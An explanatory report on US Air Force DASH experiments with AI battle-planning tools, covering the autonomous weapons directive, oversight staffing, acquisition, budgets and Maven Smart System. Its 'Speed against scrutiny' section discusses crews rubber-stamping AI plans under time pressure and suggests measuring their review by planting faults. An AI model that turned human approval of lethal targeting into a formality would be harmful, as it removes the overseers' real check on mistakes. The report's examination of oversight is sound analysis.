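The main US policy on this subject is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and attack targets by itself, while a semi-autonomous weapon attacks only the targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected.

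The directive allows autonomous weapons, but most of them need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before the military fields them. The directive does not require a "human in the loop", the phrase Claude used. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* noted before the 2023 revision that the phrase did not appear anywhere in Pentagon policy, and the revised directive does not use it either.

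"Appropriate" has no agreed definition. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* reports that in 2016 the US mission to the United Nations described the vagueness as deliberate, because the right amount of judgment depends on the situation. This is reasonable, since a crew facing an incoming missile has less time than one planning tomorrow's airstrike. But it also means the directive sets no minimum review time and no limit on how many plans one person may approve in an hour.

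The DASH tools probably fall outside the directive's main rules, which cover only weapon systems, because a program that writes a plan for a battle manager to read does not fire anything. This is less certain for a planning tool that sends approved targets straight to a missile battery, because the Pentagon's dictionary counts a weapon's related equipment as part of the weapon system. Just Security also says it is unclear where AI that proposes courses of action would fit into the policy.

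Even if the directive did apply, it would require little more of these tools. Its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes functions that point out possible targets and prioritize selected ones, as long as the operator decides which to attack. Semi-autonomous weapons do not need the senior review. An operator who accepts every suggestion has still formally selected the targets, so a tool used by a crew with severe automation bias could meet the definition.

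The directive also reproduces the Pentagon's broader ethical principles for AI, which cover AI capabilities in general and so should apply to planning software. Personnel must exercise appropriate judgment and care, and they remain responsible for how they use AI. They must also understand the technology well enough for their work, and the department must test each capability for its defined uses. The principles don't specify how much checking is enough.

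In June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Secretary of War 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered annual reviews of it. The deadline was 3 September, which matches the early September date in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December, so the January 2023 version remains the latest public one.

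The same memorandum ordered a separate policy on the use of AI in national security systems. That policy could affect tools like those at DASH more than the weapons directive does, because it could cover programs that don't count as part of a weapon.

Congress may also write rules into law. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would require human supervision, a way to intervene and records of the data and logic behind target selection, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The bill would also set up a collection of reports on failures and near misses. Such records would help reviewers find out why a tool chose the wrong vessel, but they would matter for DASH only if the final law covered planning software as well as weapons.

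Applying rules also takes staff, and by February 2026 the Pentagon office that oversees the responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten positions, according to a GAO audit described in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026). The same audit found that Pentagon AI projects did not always closely follow the department's guidelines, according to *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026).

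### Speed against scrutiny

Slow planning can get people killed. The crew of the drifting ship must order a helicopter evacuation by 17:20 to get everyone off before the ship enters the missile area. If the tow fails at 17:10 and people need 19 minutes to write a new plan, they will finish at 17:29, nine minutes too late. If software instead writes the plan in one minute, people can spend five minutes checking it and still finish by 17:16.

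Human planning was also unreliable in the trials. More than half of the crews' options at DASH 3 failed the evaluators' test. If a commander rejects software because it is sometimes wrong and relies instead on people who are wrong more often, more people may die. Supporters of the tools can also argue that people who spend less time assembling plans have more time to think about them. Williams, the Canadian captain at DASH 3, hoped that AI would free up time for "the human aspects of warfare".

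The opposing argument is that commanders may not use the extra time to think. A commander with an 18-minute advantage over the enemy can use it to check the plan or to act sooner, and in a war there will be pressure to act sooner. If the enemy also uses fast software, the side that checks less may gain the advantage, so each side has a reason to keep cutting its review. Approval could then become a formality, with an officer still responsible for the decision but without a real chance of noticing a mistake.

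Witnesses gave Congress a similar warning in September 2026, saying that human approval might not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions, Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. The danger would be greatest for attacks, because a crew can call back a tug sent to the wrong place but usually can't reverse a missile strike on the wrong building.

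The figures from the sprints suggest that crews can properly check the machine's plans at the pace of MASH but not at the output of DASH 2. Ten minutes per tasking is enough time to read and correct one plan, but not to review 300. How much the software helps a crew therefore depends partly on how few plans it shows them and how much those plans differ.

The Air Force could measure how well crews check the software's plans by planting errors in them. Airport security agencies test screeners in a similar way, by adding images of weapons to X-ray scans. At a sprint, the assessors could hide 40 faults among the plans without telling the crews which ones had them. If the crews caught 30, the catch rate would be 75 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 60 to 86 percent. Repeating the test with ten minutes per plan, then five, then two, would show how short a review can be before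 people stop finding the faults.

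## From experiment to working command-and-control systems

At the end of a DASH sprint, the Air Force has software that a crew has tried on an unclassified system, often within days of the last code change. Before a crew can use it in war, the Air Force needs a further contract, permission to run the software on an operational network, real data and trained users.

### What the Air Force takes away

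The ABMS Cross-Functional Team belongs to Air Force Futures, a headquarters office that plans the future force but does not buy equipment. Brown says the team's job is to give buyers and industry the operational requirements for the network's architecture, digital infrastructure and software.

A sprint lets the team test a requirement before anyone pays for a large system based on it. For example, a requirement to "recommend suitable weapons" would not prevent the infrared error from DASH 2. A better requirement would be for the software to receive data on cloud cover and reject any weapon that cannot see through it.

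Officials also learn which data the tools have to exchange and which companies can fix a fault quickly. What they learn about the companies may be valuable, because officials can tell little from a written proposal about how a company works with a crew.

### The DAF Battle Network and the office that buys it

The tools are meant to join the DAF Battle Network, a collection of systems that includes more than 50 programmes of record, meaning programmes with an approved place in the Pentagon's budget. According to DVIDS (2026), the network connects sensors, effectors and logistics systems to help commanders understand the situation better and decide faster.

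The office responsible for it is C3BM (Command, Control, Communications and Battle Management). Brigadier General Jason Voorheis took charge in February 2026 and described its two roles that month at an Air & Space Forces Association panel, transcribed in *DAF Battle Network* (2026). C3BM sets the technical design that lets the systems work together, and it buys the core programmes, including a cloud-based command-and-control system. The office began with an engineering team, the ABMS programme office and an Operational Response Team. It later absorbed four more divisions, including the software group Kessel Run and the division for airspace mission planning, according to the U.S. Air Force's *C3BM celebrates third year with innovation, integration*.

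Bryan Tipton, C3BM's chief engineer, plans the network around "mission threads", each a sequence of steps that leads to a result. A thread for the drifting ship might consist of detecting the ship, deciding on a tow, choosing the tug, writing the plan, sending the orders and confirming that the tow has begun. The DASH tools cover only the middle of this thread. If software saves 18 minutes of planning but the orders take an hour to reach the tug, C3BM would do better to fix the radio link first.

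The Operational Response Team looks for ways to move experiments into service. It answers to both C3BM and the Air Force Research Laboratory, builds prototypes and tries them in ShOC-N's experiments. Colonel Les Snodgrass, its chief in June 2025, told DVIDS that the team helps programmes across the "valley of death", the gap between a working prototype and a funded programme. Colonel Rowland Cardoni succeeded him that July. *C3BM ORT leadership changes hands* (Blumenstein, 2025) reports that one of Cardoni's first priorities was to experiment with things that could move into operational use.

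### Five steps to a crew's console

The Air Force has not published a full plan for moving a DASH tool into service, but officials' descriptions suggest roughly these steps. The examples are about a tool that plans the rescue of the drifting ship.

| Step | What has to happen | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | The Cross-Functional Team defines what the tool must do | The requirement omits the height of the waves |
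| Contract | C3BM finds the money and hires a company to finish and maintain the tool | No existing programme has room for it |
| Security approval | Officials permit the software to run on an operational network | The tool depends on a component that the network does not allow |
| Integration | Engineers connect the tool to live, classified data | The real fuel reports use a different format |
| Use | Crews train with the tool, and commanders decide what they may do with it | Crews trust it too much or ignore it |

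Security approval to run software on a network, called an authority to operate, can take a long time. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in September 2026 that the time from a broad agency announcement to an authority to operate "could be 18 months", according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026). He called these approvals a bottleneck and said his office was trying out AI to speed them up. By contrast, some newer contracting methods had cut the time to choose a supplier from months to days.

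At that pace, even a successful DASH tool would only just have arrived by now. The laboratory published its standing announcement in May 2025, and 18 months from then was November 2026. If the 18 months are counted from the individual calls, a tool from DASH 3 would be due in January 2027 and one from MASH in August 2027. These dates assume that the Air Force wanted the tool from the start and never paused to look for funding.

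Lieutenant Colonel Ellsworth of the Cross-Functional Team told Henley that the DASH framework was "built from the ground up" to move validated tools securely to classified networks. A common interface should help, because engineers can connect a tool to those networks the same way they do in Las Vegas. But the move could also weaken the close collaboration that makes the sprints productive, because a developer without a security clearance can't sit beside the battle manager and look at a faulty plan on a classified screen. Fixing the problem may then take much longer.

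Tools that use language models also have fewer models to choose from on classified networks. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* quotes Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, on how much work it takes to install a model on these networks. The choice of models can also change. In 2026 the Pentagon labelled the AI company Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which required vendors to remove its Claude models from their Pentagon products, and Anthropic challenged the label in court. A company that built its DASH tool around one model might have to replace that model and retest the tool, since a different model may make different mistakes.

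Data are harder to move than software. Tipton said at the AFA panel that security rules still leave data "trapped in certain pockets" at different levels of classification. A planning tool might therefore have the tug's location but not the jamming aircraft's, because that information is on a more highly classified network. The resulting plan could look complete but leave out the best way to protect the tug.

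Some crews will also lose their connection altogether. The Air Force is equipping small units with the Tactical Operations Center-Light, a set of computers and communications equipment that fits on a pallet and has to work with and without a link to distant data centres. If the link failed, a DASH tool running in a data centre would stop working for the crew. One running on the pallet would keep planning with increasingly old data, so it should at least show the crew how old the data are.

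Tucker (2026) reports in *Will airmen trust AI?* that AI agents will also need new doctrine, training and permissions before airmen are comfortable with them. Permissions for a planning tool might determine whether a battle manager may send the tool's plan straight to the tug or must ask a senior officer first.

### Large budgets and small awards

The Pentagon's research budget has no separate line for DASH. The Department of War's *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026), published in April, lists the amounts for ABMS and for two related programmes:

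| Air Force budget line, in millions of dollars | 2025, actual | 2026, enacted | 2027, requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced Battle Management System | 595.5 | 870.9 | 1,040.9 |
| Joint Fires Network | None listed | 311.4 | 314.0 |
| Open Architecture Management | 40.1 | 41.4 | 43.5 |

The 2027 ABMS request is 75 percent higher than the 2025 amount. Most of this money pays for things other than decision software. In June 2026, for example, the contractor SAIC won a place on a contract worth up to $192 million for ABMS digital infrastructure, according to ExecutiveBiz's *Beyond Aircraft & Missiles* (2026).

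The awards for the July 2026 sprint totaled about $216,000, or roughly 0.025 percent of that year's ABMS budget, though the laboratory may have paid them from another account. Even without counting the cost of the crews and the simulation, which the awards exclude, this is too little to take a tool through security approval and years of maintenance. The sprints are a cheap way to avoid a bad purchase, but a successful company needs a much larger contract from somebody else.

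### The case for owning the connections

The Air Force's main argument about acquisition is that, because the government owns the orchestrator, no supplier controls how the companies' tools connect. Kevin McFarland, a project manager at the research laboratory, told Henley that the Air Force was "no longer locked into a single vendor's closed architecture". Ohlund argues that this keeps companies competing and lets the government pick the best service as each one matures.

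Suppose the Air Force pays $2 million a year for a planning tool, and a rival offers an equally good one for $1.2 million. In a closed system, replacing the tool might require $3 million of engineering work, and the savings would take almost four years to cover that cost. The Air Force would probably keep the old tool, and its supplier would know that. If the orchestrator cuts the cost of switching to $200,000, the savings cover it in three months, and the Air Force can bargain for a lower price even if it never switches.

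Someone still has to maintain the orchestrator and the standards behind it. If that costs $1 million a year, it would exceed the $800,000 saved on one tool, but it would be worthwhile if the Air Force saved as much on each of three. Standards also change. If the laboratory adds wave height to the BattleEffect format, every company has to update its tool, and testers have to check that the tools still work together. The $43.5 million request for Open Architecture Management shows that common standards are a continuing expense, though it is not specific to DASH.

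Competition also requires a second company that is still interested. A firm that receives $36,000 for a sprint and no later contract may stop updating its tool, and two years later the Air Force would have an open interface but no other tool to connect to it. The Air Force could pay the runner-up to stay ready, but then it would have two tools to maintain and get through security approval. Keeping a second supplier seems to be the weakest part of the plug-and-play argument so far. MASH showed that different companies' tools could run together, which is much easier than keeping several suppliers in business.

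Opinions in the Pentagon differ on how much else the government should own. Stanley would rather pay for a licence and leave development to the company, but the laboratory's July 2026 call sought unlimited rights in non-commercial software. A reasonable compromise would be for the government to own the orchestrator and the data formats and license the tools. Taylor Herron of Palantir, which makes the Maven Smart System, said at the AFA panel that the services should be strict about data formats and more flexible about how each user works. This is sensible advice, though it also suits Palantir, which sells software for combining data.

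### Capstone 2025

ShOC-N runs larger experiments alongside DASH. Finney said that as products from its short sprints mature, the staff put them into events such as Capstone or Bamboo Eagle, a series of large Air Force exercises. A DASH tool would therefore most likely be used next in one of these events.

Capstone 2025, the last event of that year's series, brought in the Navy, the Marine Corps, Britain, Canada and soldiers from US Army Pacific (Henley, *Capstone 2025*). Crews used existing software to choose targets and revise plans during operations. They generated more than 300 solutions while tracking over 500 friendly assets. The scenario included bad weather, aircraft dropping out and an enemy that reacted. These conditions would be useful tests for the DASH tools.

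The crews fought the same scenario with the same targets each day for five days, while the organisers made the environment more complex. Early on, operators noticed discrepancies in the recommendations of a targeting tool called Maverick. They changed its priorities, and its recommendations became more accurate. The improvement is encouraging, but the operators may have tuned Maverick to targets they had already seen.

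DASH and Capstone share the vocabulary of the Transformational Model, but there is no public evidence that they shared software. Henley mentions "match-effector and COA generation tools" at Capstone, though the named tools came from outside DASH. DefenseScoop (2025) lists Maverick among Palantir's products and quotes Finney as saying that it is meant to automate the matching of effectors. According to the U.S. Air Force's *ShOC-N Capstone, Human-Machine Teaming experimentation to optimize the kill chain*, Maverick had also appeared in an earlier event, Capstone 24B, before the first DASH sprint.

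ShOC-N has also moved improvements from Capstone into exercises. AFCEA reports that better tracking of friendly assets was going into Bamboo Eagle 26-1, and that further sprints would improve replanning for Bamboo Eagle 26-3 later in 2026. DASH tools are supposed to take the same route, but the software in these reports had the advantage of building on a system already in wide use.

### Maven Smart System already ranks options

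That system is the Maven Smart System, which Palantir builds and every US combatant command uses. (A combatant command directs US forces in a region or for a worldwide task.) Maven puts data from satellites, drones, radar and other sources on one map and uses AI to mark possible targets. A user can then compare the aircraft or weapons that could strike a target by time, distance and fuel, choose one and order the attack. For strikes, these steps are very close to Match Effectors.

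Maven is far ahead of the DASH tools in actual use. It reportedly had more than 20,000 users in May 2025, and CSIS infers from Palantir's growth claims that it had about 80,000 a year later. US forces used it to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran. The strikes demonstrated speed on a scale that no sprint can match, but the target count, like the 6,000 solutions at DASH 2, does not measure how many of the choices were good.

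Maven began in 2017 as a way to analyse drone video and grew to include some planning, while DASH begins with a list of decisions and asks companies to write software for each. The Air Force's model also covers rescue, resupply and the protection of a damaged ship, for which a target-centred system may be a poor fit. But the two efforts are becoming more similar. Stanley said that the Pentagon was adding supply chains and the readiness and location of forces to Maven, and these additions overlap with Posture and Sustain Assets.

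In March 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered that Maven become a programme of record, which he wrote would provide "stable funding and resourcing", according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). The Pentagon requested $2.3 billion for 2027 for Maven and the Joint Fires Network, an all-service battle management system that C3BM now runs.

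The Air Force does not appear to have announced a plan to connect the DASH tools to Maven. Connecting them would be technically plausible, since Palantir showed in March 2026 that Maven could take in object detections from another company's AI. A DASH tool could use Maven's data and send its plans back to Maven's map, so the crew would not need another screen.

Such a link would complicate the argument about ownership. The Air Force could still replace the planning tool through its own orchestrator, but every replacement would depend on data from Palantir's platform. If Palantir changed the format or raised the price, competition among planning tools would not help much. The Air Force would need firm rights to its data and a documented way to export the data.

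### No public report of a DASH tool in service

As of early December 2026, no public report appears to name a DASH tool that has reached a classified network or an operational unit, or a company that has won a follow-on contract for such a tool. The strongest official statement describes an early step, well short of installing software. Cardoni said after the July sprint that working with the laboratory had enabled his team "to project transition opportunities" with the DAF Battle Network.

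The Air Force may have moved a tool, particularly to a classified network, without announcing it. It has hidden most of the companies' names from the beginning, so an outsider might not recognise a DASH product in a later contract. The sprints could also have influenced the requirements for other programmes, even if none of the original code survived. This would fit their stated purpose but would be very difficult to trace from public documents.

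### Plans for 2027, other services and allies

The Air Force has not published a schedule of DASH events for 2027, as far as public reports show. It hopes to invite members of every military service to future experiments, according to DefenseScoop. Ellsworth told Henley after MASH that the next step was to integrate with each service's own approach to modernising data and decisions.

That will be difficult because the other services are buying systems of their own. Munoz's *Pentagon budget 2027* reports that the Army alone requested $3.7 billion for command-and-control and communications programmes in 2027. The Army's data could arrive in a form that an Air Force tool can't read, even if Ellsworth is right that the DASH software is "directly translatable" in the sense that an Army officer also has to match means to ends. At Capstone 2025, much of the work with the Marines and the Army was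 aligning the types of data they exchanged inside Maven.

The Navy took part in Capstone only from within ShOC-N, and Lieutenant Colonel Schultz said he hoped to share data links with the Navy more widely. ShOC-N expected its results to inform Project Convergence, an Army-led series of experiments, and to help connect the Army's firing solutions to the Air Force's targeting tools. Tipton favours all the services adopting one system for some functions, and gives the Joint Fires Network as an example. A common system avoids a lot of translation between systems, but the services have to agree on it, and each has less freedom to change its part.

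Plans for allies depend on sharing data before sharing decision tools. C3BM wants allies to see the same data in its cloud-based system and build software there. Britain went further in the Capstone experiment, running its own AI planning tool, Air Power 4.0, in parallel with the American systems over a network that links allied battle laboratories. AFCEA reported earlier that laboratories in Australia and New Zealand were due to join the network in 2025.

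Sharing information in wartime raises harder policy questions than sharing it on the laboratory network, which is for experiments. Tipton said that engineers and policy specialists have to work on these questions together, because a good technical design can make the rules simpler to apply. If the nearest tug to the drifting ship belonged to an ally, for instance, the crew would need permission to tell its captain where the missile area begins. That permission would be much easier to give if software could release the boundary without revealing how US intelligence had found it.
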